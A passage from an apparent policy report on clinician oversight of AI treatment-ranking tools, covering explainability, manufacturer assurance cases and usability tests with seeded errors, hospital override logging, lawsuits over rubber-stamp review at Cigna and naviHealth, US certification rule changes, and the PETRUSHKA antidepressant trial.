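The plain-language summary of a tool's method that the FDA accepts under Criterion 4 can help a doctor decide whether to use the tool for a patient at all. Ziadeh and Knoche note that experts tend to value this kind of general information more than explanations of single recommendations. However, model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's training data, known biases and intended use, reduced automation bias in some of the studies they reviewed but showed no effect in others.

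A summary alone doesn't let a doctor independently review one patient's ranking, because it is identical for every patient. It would read the same whether the tool had used the right kidney result or the wrong one, and whether treatment A led treatment B by two points or by twenty. The doctor also needs the values the tool used, with their dates and any gaps, as well as the rule that set the order, the size of the lead and its margin of error. She can then catch bad data, near ties and a score that ignores the patient's priorities. She still can't check whether the model's predictions are accurate, so she has to rely on studies of its performance.

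### Validation or explanation?

Some researchers conclude that validation should come first. *To explain or not to explain?* describes the view that health professionals care more about getting useful information from a trustworthy source than about fully understanding how it was produced. On this view, a system that has proved accurate enough doesn't have to provide explanations. Explanations can even do harm, because a doctor may read a correlation as a cause. If a tool lists weight as a reason for ranking treatment A above treatment B, the doctor might wrongly tell the patient that losing weight would make B work better.

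Doctors' attitudes give this view some support. Participants in Nagendran and colleagues' study rated randomised trial evidence as more important than observational evidence to their use of an AI system. Several clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* wanted proof that the tool improved outcomes before they would trust it. Human experts can't always explain themselves either, and a researcher quoted in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* described clinicians as "black boxes too".

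A model can perform well for bad reasons and then fail when circumstances change. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. Such visits do tend to precede death, so the model could pass a validation study in the hospitals that supplied its data but be badly wrong in a hospital where priests visit every patient.

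This is a good reason to provide explanations, but mainly to the people who build and audit models. They can look for suspicious patterns across thousands of patients, as *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends. Doctors see one patient at a time, and Jabbour's experiment suggests that they may not react even when an explanation points to something plainly irrelevant.

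Validation can show that a model performs well on average, but not that a particular patient's kidney result is out of date. It therefore makes sense for makers and hospitals to test the model's accuracy and investigate its reasoning before doctors use it, and to give doctors the facts they can check for each patient. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* reports that clinicians particularly want reasons when the AI's output differs from their own judgement, and Xu and colleagues suggest reserving more detailed evidence for those cases.

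## What should the manufacturer document?

A doctor can't test a statistical model during an eight-minute appointment, so she depends on work the manufacturer did earlier. Manufacturers already document much of this work, usually separately in a risk file, a validation report and a manual, for example, but none of these documents has to show that doctors still decide for themselves. An assurance case can bring them together because it states a claim about the system, the argument for that claim and the evidence for each step of the argument.

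Engineers have long used assurance cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, but these can go badly wrong. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, even though it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". A manufacturer could just as easily assume that the clinician makes the decision whatever the system recommends. To guard against this, it can write down, before collecting any evidence, which findings would defeat each claim.

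### A worked case for the diabetes tool

The top claim might be that doctors adding a second diabetes drug at a planned appointment can reach their own decision with the ranking on the screen, and that they do so in practice. The first part depends mostly on the software and its documents, while the second depends on doctors' behaviour, which most of the legal tests leave out.

| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
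|---|---|---|
| **Scope.** Doctors use the tool only for the decision and patients it suits | Intended-use statement, with marketing and training that match it | A trainer tells doctors to order whatever comes first |
| **Basis of the order.** Doctors can find out why A is above B and which drugs are absent | Description of how the tool scores, sorts and leaves out drugs | An outsider who follows the description gets a different list |
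| **Display.** The screen shows this patient's data, any gaps and the size of the lead | Screenshots for awkward patients, and a check that doctors understand them | Doctors can't tell that A and B are nearly tied |
| **User behaviour.** Doctors reject a poor top option and have their own reasons | Risk analysis and usability test | Doctors follow seeded errors more often than the pass mark allows |
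| **Monitoring.** The maker would notice if any of this stopped being true | Change log, repeat tests and data from hospitals | An update reorders many lists and nobody repeats the test |

No law or standard requires a manufacturer to build this case. Liu and Liu propose a similar "autonomy safety case", which links a system's authority to evidence from where it runs and to the risks that remain. Their proposal mainly covers what software may do. A tool that only ranks drugs has no such authority to justify, but its influence on clinicians still needs evidence.

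### Intended use and the sales pitch

The intended-use statement comes first because the rest of the file depends on it. For the diabetes tool, it might read:

> This tool ranks drugs A, B, C and D by the predicted chance that an adult with type 2 diabetes will reach their blood sugar target. It is for doctors adding a second drug to metformin at a planned appointment. It does not score side effects, cost or the patient's preferences. It is not for pregnant patients or anyone who needs treatment that day.

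The third sentence matters most for independence, because it tells the doctor what the ranking leaves her to decide.

Marketing and product design can undermine documentation that says the system only supports clinical judgement. For example, a website that promises "the right drug in one click" and a dashboard for clinic managers that marks doctors in red when they depart from the ranking both encourage doctors to rely on it, whatever the manual says. Advertising a high rate of agreement between doctors and the system is also a problem, because it may only show how often doctors follow the ranking.

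Contradictions like these can have legal consequences. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) defines a device's intended purpose partly by what the maker says in promotional material, and Article 7 prohibits misleading claims. In the United States, the FDA can infer intended use from advertisements and what sales staff say. A maker would struggle to argue that it doesn't intend doctors to "rely primarily" on the list if its brochure tells them they needn't check it. The maker should therefore compare every web page, slide and training video with the statement before release, and keep dated copies in the file.

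### The order and the screen

The manufacturer should describe the ranking in enough detail for an outsider to rebuild it, including the definition of the score, the sorting rule, and how the tool handles ties and missing values. To check the description, the manufacturer can give it to an engineer from outside the team, along with the predictions for 50 invented patients, and see whether she produces the same 50 lists as the tool. If a language model writes the ranking, the order may change between identical runs, and the manufacturer should report how often it does.

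The file should distinguish drugs that are missing for every patient from those excluded for one patient, perhaps because of an allergy. Dennis and colleagues' model, for example, left out tirzepatide for everyone because of a lack of data. A doctor who sees three drugs where she expected four should be able to tell which has happened. The FDA recommends that makers of non-device CDS use inputs that don't omit material information, and it mentions a "prioritized schema" as an example of logic that doctors should be able to follow. It doesn't specifically recommend listing the treatments that a tool can't rank.

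The file should include both a written description of the screen and screenshots for difficult patients, such as one with no recorded weight, one whose kidney result is 14 months old, and one whose weight somebody typed in as 700 kg. The FDA's recommended disclosures cover missing, corrupted and unexpected values, so the 700 kg entry is a fair test. If the tool silently replaces 700 with an average and ranks the drugs as usual, the display sub-claim is false.

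### Over-reliance as a use error

Device makers generally follow ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management, which covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The companion usability standard, IEC 62366-1, defines a use error roughly as something a user does or fails to do that leads to a result other than the one the maker intended or the user expected. Ordering the top-ranked treatment when it is wrong fits that definition if the maker meant the doctor to check the ranking. This error is easy to overlook because the doctor has used the software's controls correctly.

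Suppose the top option is clearly wrong for 2% of patients, and the list leads doctors to order it in 30% of those cases. Then 6 in every 1,000 patients get the wrong drug because of the list. A manufacturer that assumes doctors catch every mistake would record that number as zero.

ISO 14971 makes that assumption hard to defend because it requires manufacturers to verify that their risk controls are effective. A manufacturer that counts the doctor's review as a control therefore needs evidence of how often that review catches errors. The standard also ranks controls by priority: safer design, then protective measures, then warnings and training. For an outdated kidney result, the controls in that order could be a tool that withholds the ranking until someone enters a new result, a pharmacist who checks the order, and a warning in the manual. The statement "The final decision rests with the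 clinician" is a warning, so it is in the lowest-priority group.

### A test the tool could fail

A usability test for the behaviour sub-claim could recruit 120 doctors who prescribe for diabetes in ordinary clinics, including recently qualified ones, and none who helped to design the tool. They would get only the training that customers get. Each would see 14 patients, played by actors, for eight minutes each, or nearly two hours in total. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, would have the ranking and the others would work without it. Most of the rankings would be sound, but a few cases would be designed so that following the ranking would be a mistake.

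| Trap | What the doctor should do | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A is first, but the notes record an allergy to it | Choose another drug | None of the 60 doctors with the list orders A |
| D is first because the tool used another patient's blood result | Notice the mistake or reject D | D is less than 10 points more common than without the list |
| The best drug isn't on the list | Consider it anyway | It is less than 10 points rarer than without the list |
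| A and B are nearly tied, and the patient hates injections but says so only if asked | Ask, then choose B | The choice of B differs by less than 15 points when the order changes |

The tied case includes a preference because without one, neither drug would be a mistake. In this case, the maker should put drug A first for half the doctors who have the list and drug B first for the other half. An interviewer should ask the doctors to explain their choices after the last patient, because asking after each patient would prompt them to think harder about the next one.

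These pass marks are illustrations. A manufacturer should base its own on the possible harm, since an allergic reaction can kill, while a poor choice of diabetes drug can usually be corrected at the next blood test. It should set and date the pass marks before the test, along with what it will do if the tool fails, because a manufacturer that has already seen a 12-point effect will be tempted to set the limit at 15. If the tool fails, the manufacturer should change the design and test it on different doctors.

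Even a test of this size has limited precision. If none of the 60 doctors orders the drug the patient is allergic to, the maker can barely rule out a true rate of 5%. Differences of 10 or 15 points are harder to rule out with a single case, so the maker may need several versions of each trap or more doctors. The test also can't show how doctors will behave after months of ordinary use.

### What the existing guidance on testing covers

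IEC 62366-1 sets out a process for designing a safe user interface. The manufacturer specifies the users and the setting, identifies the situations in which a use error could cause harm, improves the design through early tests, and evaluates the final version. The standard doesn't set a number of participants or an acceptable failure rate. It also doesn't specifically call for tests in which the software's advice is wrong, so a manufacturer could follow the process and test only whether doctors can find and read the list of treatments.

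The FDA's 2016 human-factors guidance for devices focuses on "critical tasks", which could cause serious harm if a user performs them wrongly or not at all. Rejecting an unsafe top option could well be one. The guidance recommends testing the final design under realistic conditions with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, and investigating the cause of each error. Fifteen people are often enough to expose a confusing button, but too few to measure over-reliance. If one doctor in ten would follow a particular wrong ranking, there is about a one-in-five chance that a test with 15 doctors would include none who would follow it.

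DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early studies in real care, is the only one of the three documents that directly addresses agreement between clinicians and AI. Under it, researchers should report how far users agreed with the system, why they departed from its recommendations, and whether they changed their minds because of it. But the guideline covers only what a paper reports, so a study could comply fully even if every doctor in it followed every wrong recommendation. It also doesn't call for seeded errors.

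### Updates and monitoring

An update can invalidate earlier test results, so the change log should record what changed, why, which sub-claims it affects, whether the manufacturer repeated any tests, and how many rankings changed. Suppose the manufacturer runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 stored patient records, and the top option changes for 140 of them. If 120 of those were near ties, the manufacturer should concentrate on the other 20.

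The log should cover changes to the screen as well as the model, because adding a ready-made order for drug A could change what doctors do without changing the model's predictions. If the tool uses another company's language model, the manufacturer also needs to know when that company updates it.

Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending a system's actions when the conditions that supported them no longer hold. A manufacturer could apply this to a ranking, for instance by switching to an unranked list until it has repeated the usability test.

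To monitor behaviour, the manufacturer needs records of both what the tool recommended and what the human decided. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes such records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps to decide whether to authorise treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians evidently changed some of the AI's decisions, though the records alone don't show whether they were right to. For the diabetes tool, most of this evidence would have to come from hospitals.

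### The rise and fall of "source attributes"

Since January 2025, some American hospitals have also received documentation through the certification rules for electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets these rules, and hospitals need certified records for a Medicare programme that affects their payments. Its HTI-1 rule made the developers of certified records disclose "source attributes" of decision support, in effect a model card. *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, from AHIMA, an association of health information professionals, lists 13 attributes for "evidence-based" tools and 31 for "predictive" tools, which learn from data.

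The 31 attributes include who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, its performance and the plan for maintaining it. They also include its intended role in decisions, such as whether it informs clinical management or replaces it. The attributes would help with the scope and basis sub-claims, but they don't cover how doctors respond when the tool is wrong. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that developers had to provide the attributes only for predictive tools they supplied as part of a certified product. If a hospital bought the diabetes tool separately and connected it, the tool's maker had no duty under this rule.

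In December 2025 the government proposed removing the attributes. The American Hospital Association asked it to keep them, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026), but ONC removed them in its final rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect on 28 December, so the HTI-1 requirements remain in force until then. HTI-5 also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. In the programme's rules on safe design, it replaces the requirement for final usability testing and reporting with a statement from the developer that it has complied.

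Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons for removing the model card requirement: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and nondiscrimination rules. The first reason has some merit, since a doctor can't use a general description to check whether one patient's ranking is right. But some opponents of the removal pointed out that the cards' real readers are the hospital teams that choose and monitor tools. The FDA argument is weak for any ranking tool that counts as non-device CDS, because the agency doesn't review it.

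HTI-5 keeps one requirement that bears directly on behaviour, which is that certified records must support feedback from users of evidence-based tools. ONC's *DSI Explainer* (2024) says this feedback could include whether the user viewed, accepted, declined, ignored, overrode or modified the advice. The requirement doesn't cover predictive tools, so it could apply to a hand-written set of diabetes rules but not to a model that learned from 100,000 prescriptions, even though the model's reasoning is harder for a doctor to check.

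Hospitals can still ask for all of this in their contracts. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC may revisit AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6, but it is unclear whether that would bring back any disclosure requirements.

### What a maker has to write

The file's legal status varies by jurisdiction. The table applies if the diabetes tool is a class IIa device in the EU and non-device CDS in the United States.

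| Document | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intended-use statement | Mandatory | Recommended |
| Consistent marketing and training | Mandatory not to mislead | No file required, but claims can make the tool a device |
| How the tool scores, orders and omits options | Design information mandatory, without this level of detail | Summary of method and data recommended |
| Patient's inputs and missing data on screen | No specific rule for rankings | Recommended |
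| Risk analysis | Mandatory, including use errors; over-reliance not named | Not required |
| Usability test | Evidence of safe use mandatory; method left to the maker | Sometimes needed, according to the FDA |
| Change log | Control of changes mandatory | Not required |
| Assurance case, seeded errors and fixed pass marks | Not required | Not required |

If the American tool were a device, its maker would also need a quality system with risk management and control of design changes. In Europe, the AI Act may later add duties on automation bias. ISO 14971 and IEC 62366-1 are voluntary standards, but makers commonly use them to show that they meet the law.

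### What makers publish

Public documentation is often incomplete. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) compared the documents for 12 models from Epic, a large maker of health record software, with the items in 15 reporting guidelines. The typical document contained about 39% of the items that applied to it. The study predates HTI-1, which may have improved documentation for a while.

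European device law hasn't guaranteed much openness either. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr, Citro and colleagues scored the public documentation of 14 AI products for radiology that were legally on sale in the EU. Scores ranged from 6% to 61%, with a median of 29%. Training data and limitations were among the main gaps. Makers may well hold better documents than they publish, since notified bodies can examine confidential technical files for products in these classes. A hospital considering a tool usually can't see those files unless the maker shares them.

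## What can a hospital learn from its own records?

A hospital can rarely see a manufacturer's confidential files, but it can record how its own doctors use the ranking. Unlike a usability test, these records cover real patients over months of ordinary work. Their main weakness is that the software logs only what happens on the screen, but a doctor does much of her thinking while talking to the patient.

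### What to record for each patient

The table lists, in time order, the events a log should record for two invented patients who need a second diabetes drug. Their doctors both saw the same ranking.

| Event | Strong record | Weak record |
|---|---|---|
| Data shown | 10:02. Every input with its date, including a kidney result from three weeks ago | "Patient data loaded" |
| First judgement | 10:06. B, "has refused injections before" | None |
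| List shown | 10:06. A 62%, B 60%, C 51%, D 40%, each give or take 5 points | "Ranking displayed" |
| Evidence opened | 10:07. Margin of error, for 20 seconds | Not recorded |
| Option chosen | 10:08. B | A |
| Reason given | 10:08. "A's lead is within the margin, and she won't inject" | "Clinically appropriate", from a menu |
| Order signed | 10:09 | 10:09 |
| Model version | 3.2, stored with the list | Not recorded |

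The strong record is evidence that the doctor chose B before she saw the ranking and kept it for a reason specific to this patient. It doesn't show that B was the better drug, or that she would have rejected D if the tool had ranked D first. A record that ended in A could be just as strong if she had chosen A and given her reason before she saw the list.

The weak record supports only the claim that an authorised doctor signed an order for A while the ranking was on. She may have spent seven minutes discussing needles and tablets without recording any of it. The record isn't evidence that she was careless, but it won't help the hospital answer a later claim that she was.

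The software should store the values that were on the screen at the time, because if the laboratory corrects a kidney result the next day, a screen rebuilt from the patient's file would show a number the doctor never saw. The log should also mark patients for whom the tool was off or hid its list. The hospital should interpret the "evidence opened" entry with some caution, because a page can be open while the doctor is talking rather than reading. If the hospital asks for a first judgement in only one consultation in ten, most records will not contain a first judgement.

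The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short to compare one winter with the next.

### Reading the totals

Two doctors who respond the same way to similar rankings can have different override rates, so a low rate doesn't by itself show that a doctor follows the list. Suppose both doctors override the top option in 5% of rankings with a clear leader and 30% of near ties. If near ties make up 20 of the first doctor's 100 patients and 80 of her colleague's 100, she overrides the top option for 10% of her patients and her colleague does so for 25%.

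The hospital should therefore split cases by difficulty before it compares doctors. The top option's lead over the next option is a convenient measure of difficulty, but it misses difficulties that aren't in the tool's data, such as a patient being unable to afford drug A. Small samples can also mislead, because a doctor who overrides 10% of rankings in the long run has about a one-in-eight chance of overriding none in 20 patients.

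**Time from display to signature** is better evidence that a doctor did not review the supporting material than that she did. She cannot read three study reports in three seconds, but a three-second signature is harmless if the case was easy and she had already agreed on option A with the patient. A ten-minute gap may only mean that she was interrupted. It helps to compare each doctor's times across different cases. If she typically signs after 15 seconds when A has a clear lead and after 50 when a result is missing, she is probably noticing the difference. If she takes 15 seconds in both situations, someone should ask her why, though she may do her checking before the list appears.

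**Overrides when the tool is wrong** are the most informative figure. A hospital can measure them without planting errors, because real tools make mistakes. Suppose an update misreads one laboratory's units for two weeks and puts treatment D first for 40 patients who should have had A or B. If doctors order A or B for 30 of them, they have avoided 75% of the errors (95% interval about 60% to 86%). If their usual override rate is 15%, this is good evidence that they respond to the quality of the ranking. If the rate had stayed near 15%, their overrides would seem to have little to do with whether the tool was right. The doctors might not be at fault, however, if nothing on the screen revealed the error, and in that case the hospital should fix the display first.

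Reviewers need to read a sample of agreements as well as overrides to find less obvious errors, because a doctor who follows a wrong ranking is recorded as agreeing with it. An override is not necessarily good judgement either, as the responses to red alerts in the Kenyan trial showed.

A change in the override rate over several months is hard to interpret without knowing doctors' first judgements. Suppose the rate falls from 20% in January to 10% in December. The table shows two possible explanations, with figures per 100 patients, on the assumption that doctors never abandon a first judgement that matches the top option.

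| | January | December, if doctors have learned | December, if doctors defer more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement matches the top option | 70 | 85 | 70 |
| Doctor switches to the top option | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Doctor overrides | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Switch rate | 33% | 33% | 67% |

The override rate is the same in both versions of December, but the switch rate doubles only in the second. A new guideline or a better model could also make doctors' choices match the tool's rankings more often. Even the first version isn't entirely reassuring, because doctors may have learned which options the tool ranks highest rather than which ones suit their patients.

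### Two disputes about nominal review

In two American lawsuits, patients are using insurers' records to argue that human review was a formality. Both cases concern whether an insurer should pay for care, and the tools involved don't rank treatments. The reviewers work for the insurer and don't treat the patient, so a fast signature from one of them is more suspicious than one from a clinician who has just seen the patient.

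The first case is PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which the insurer Cigna uses to check whether the diagnosis on a claim justifies the test or treatment. Cigna's doctors sign the denials. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported from internal documents that these doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor had rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that pace. The doctors received a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in ten seconds. When doctors sign in batches, an average time can't show whether anyone looked at a particular claim.

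In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admits that it uses PxDx for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments, including to determine whether they are medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

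The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case against Cigna proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Assuming the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, the judge held that Cigna had breached a promise that a medical director would decide, because it let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the algorithm. He has not found that Cigna's doctors actually worked this way.

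Cigna's records also helped it. One of its medical officers declared that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter, and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter on file. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge dismissed those three plaintiffs' claims about PxDx. A hospital should be able to prove whether its tool played any part in a decision.

The case is still far from a verdict. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people. Both sides proposed 11 January 2027 as the deadline for Cigna's response in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

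The second case is about nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth now owns. The tool compares a patient with about 6 million earlier ones and predicts how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT* reprints a 2023 story about an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder, for whom the tool predicted 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that number when asserting that she no longer qualified for care, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes showed that she couldn't dress herself or get to the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". The medical director gave the tool's own output as part of the reason she no longer qualified, and a reason like that is a warning sign in any log.

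STAT's reporters also found that naviHealth had an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that employees who strayed from the predictions risked losing their jobs, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) notes that the target had previously been 3%. The threat of dismissal is much stronger evidence that the tool directs decisions than close agreement alone, which would prove little, because it gives employees a reason to follow the tool whatever the patient's condition. naviHealth maintains that the tool is a guide and doesn't determine coverage.

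The surviving claims against UnitedHealth concern whether it broke a contractual statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to produce documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care, and about its internal AI board's oversight of the nH Predict tool. The court postponed deciding whether the tool made coverage decisions. In September it allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and, in a *Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

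Records can also make a tool look worse than it is. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that the 90% figure often quoted as nH Predict's error rate comes from the complaint and is the share of appeals that succeeded. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. They probably had stronger cases than the rest, so the true error rate could be much lower. A hospital would make the same mistake if it judged its ranking tool only by the cases that doctors complained about.

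### When the record becomes a target

Cigna's scorecards and naviHealth's alleged target would push staff towards speed and agreement. A hospital could create the opposite problem by rewarding signs of independence, because doctors would learn to produce them.

If every order needs a written reason, some doctors will paste the same sentence each time. Software can count identical reasons but can't identify the false ones. "Prefers a tablet" may be true of 40 patients in a row, so the reviewer has to check whether their notes mention injections.

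A minimum override rate would be worse. If managers expect doctors to reject the top option 10% of the time, the easiest way to comply is to choose B over A when the two are nearly tied. This does patients little harm, but the override rate no longer shows whether doctors would reject a bad ranking. A doctor who is short of her quota at the end of the month might even order C. Overrides that cluster just before a reporting deadline, or that occur only in near ties, suggest that doctors are overriding to meet the quota. Timing is the better clue, because an honest doctor would also override most often in near ties.

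Reasons drafted by AI are harder to detect because they can be specific and accurate. A language model with access to the notes could write that treatment A suits this patient because of her kidney function, her weight and her dislike of daily tablets, and the doctor could accept the text with one click. The hospital can test such text by asking the same model to justify treatment B. If the case for B is equally convincing, the original text is very weak evidence of why the doctor chose A. The hospital should therefore log whether the doctor typed the reason, edited a draft or accepted one unchanged. Accepting a draft unchanged doesn't prove carelessness, since the draft may match the doctor's thinking exactly.

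The best protection is to keep these figures out of pay, promotion and league tables. The hospital can also ask doctors for their reasons in a random sample of consultations, and have a colleague talk to a few of them the same day, because reasons are much harder to fake in a short conversation than in a text box.

### Watching the staff

A log that can show whether doctors review a ranking also records, to the second, how long each doctor takes. Doctors may reasonably object, because a manager could criticise a doctor for signing quickly when she had already thought the case through. Doctors may also leave a page open for 30 seconds without reading it, just to lengthen the recorded time, which wastes the patient's time and makes the data less reliable.

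Lawyers may want the records too. The Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on the discipline of naviHealth employees who recommended care, though it refused to order the disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee. So a hospital shouldn't promise its doctors that nobody outside will ever see their logs.

Reporting only group totals would protect doctors, but it could hide a doctor who orders the top-ranked option for every patient. A reasonable compromise is to show managers the totals and let a senior clinician see names only when a pattern persists after adjusting for how difficult the cases were. The doctor should see the same records and have a chance to explain them before anyone draws a conclusion. The hospital doesn't need to track keystrokes or eye movements, and it should tell staff in advance what it does collect and how long it keeps it.

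### What current hospital guidance asks for

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued joint guidance on using AI responsibly. Its seven elements cover governance, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, privacy, data security, risk and bias, and training, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe the guidance as non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

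According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings*, hospitals should test a tool locally before deploying it and monitor it continuously. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) adds that they should ask vendors for model cards and data on bias, and train clinicians for their roles. Asking vendors for this information will matter more once the American rule on source attributes ends.

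In 2026 CHAI published playbooks on putting the guidance into practice, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the certification recognises hospitals with suitable governance, safeguards, monitoring and education, but doesn't validate individual tools. One of the five areas in its standards is monitoring safety, effectiveness and responsible use. None of the five specifically covers whether clinicians follow AI too readily, so a certificate wouldn't be evidence that doctors decide independently. But a hospital that already has a monitoring programme could add override rates and case reviews to it with fairly little extra work.

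### A review cycle

The hospital should agree on its triggers before it turns the tool on, for the same reason that a manufacturer should fix its pass marks before a test. The triggers could go in the "automation scope of practice" that Liu and Liu suggest, a document that records what a system may do and under what conditions. The thresholds below are examples for the diabetes tool.

| When | What the hospital checks | Trigger | Response |
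|---|---|---|---|
| Any day | Reports of wrong data or unsafe rankings | One top option that could seriously harm a patient | Hide the list that day and look for the cause |
| After each update | Old and new rankings for the same 1,000 patients | The top option changes for more than 20 patients who weren't near ties | Keep the old version until a clinician has reviewed the changes |
| Each month | Overrides and signing times, by difficulty | Neither changes when a result is missing or out of date | Talk to doctors, then change the display or allow more time |
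| Each quarter | 30 overrides and 30 agreements | Doctors followed a clearly poor top option in two or more agreements | Switch to an unranked list and test with seeded errors |
| Each year | Simulated errors, patients' results and, where ethical, random withholding | Doctors still follow bad rankings after a redesign, or patients do worse with the tool | Withdraw the tool |

The quarterly check should be a blind second review, which would take about five hours for 60 records. Because the sample is small, the true rate of bad decisions could be nearly 10% even if reviewers found none among 30 agreements. Reviewers should combine their findings over several quarters before concluding that bad decisions are rare, but they needn't wait to act on a dangerous case.

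Someone who didn't choose the tool should lead the review and have the authority to switch the tool off. Except in an emergency, the first response to a trigger should be to look for an innocent explanation, because hiding a useful ranking has drawbacks too. Newer doctors may never have chosen a second diabetes drug without the list, so the hospital should make sure they can do so before it has to take the list away.

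## If patients do better, does the clinician's independence matter?

A hospital's records might show that its doctors nearly always follow the ranking and that their patients are doing better than before. The hospital would then have to decide whether the doctors' lack of independence is a problem. Two trials of tools that rank antidepressants come closest to testing this situation.

### The PETRUSHKA trial

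*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*, published in JAMA in March 2026, reports a trial of PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool that ranks antidepressants for adults with depression. Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues recruited 540 patients at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK. They randomly assigned 271 to the tool and 269 to usual care, then counted how many stopped taking their drug within eight weeks.

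*Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool gives each drug a score based equally on its predicted effect on symptoms, the predicted chance that the patient will stay on it, and its side effects. The patient says which side effects she most wants to avoid, and these count for more within the side-effects third. If two drugs tie on everything else, but one tends to cause weight gain and the other nausea, the tool ranks the second higher for a patient who dreads gaining weight.

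| Outcome | With the tool | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the drug within 8 weeks, for any reason | 17% (41 of 241) | 27% (69 of 252) |
| Stopped within 8 weeks because of side effects | 9% | 16% |
| Average self-rated depression at 24 weeks (scale of 0 to 27) | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Average self-rated anxiety at 24 weeks (scale of 0 to 21) | 4.6 | 5.8 |

After statistical adjustment, patients with the tool were 38% less likely to stop their drug (95% interval 12% to 56%). This result covers 493 of the 540 patients, so it is fairly solid. The symptom results are much weaker because only 129 patients in each group, fewer than half, had a depression score at 24 weeks. Patients also knew whether the tool had helped choose their drug, which could have affected how they rated themselves. Psychiatric News' *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026)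 reports that assessors who didn't know which group a patient was in found no significant difference in symptoms at 8 or 24 weeks.

The researchers said they did not blind everyone because a sham tool would have recommended drugs at random, which could have harmed patients (quoted in Gratzer, 2026). Adding a third group might have avoided that problem. Patients in this group could have answered the questions about side effects and then discussed their answers with a doctor who saw no ranking. Without such a group, nobody can tell whether patients did better because the tool matched them to better drugs or because someone asked what they wanted. Cipriani acknowledges this in HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, and says his team's next study will try to separate these effects.

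### Who chose the drug?

Before PETRUSHKA produced its list, the doctor could exclude drugs because of the patient's medical history or other medicines. The tool then displayed three antidepressants in order. For each one, it used up to five dots to show how strongly it recommended the drug, and it gave the predicted chance of the side effects that mattered to the patient. It revealed a drug's name only after someone had selected it. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Choosing the right antidepressant for people with unipolar depression* (2022), the patient made the selection and could ask the doctor for support.

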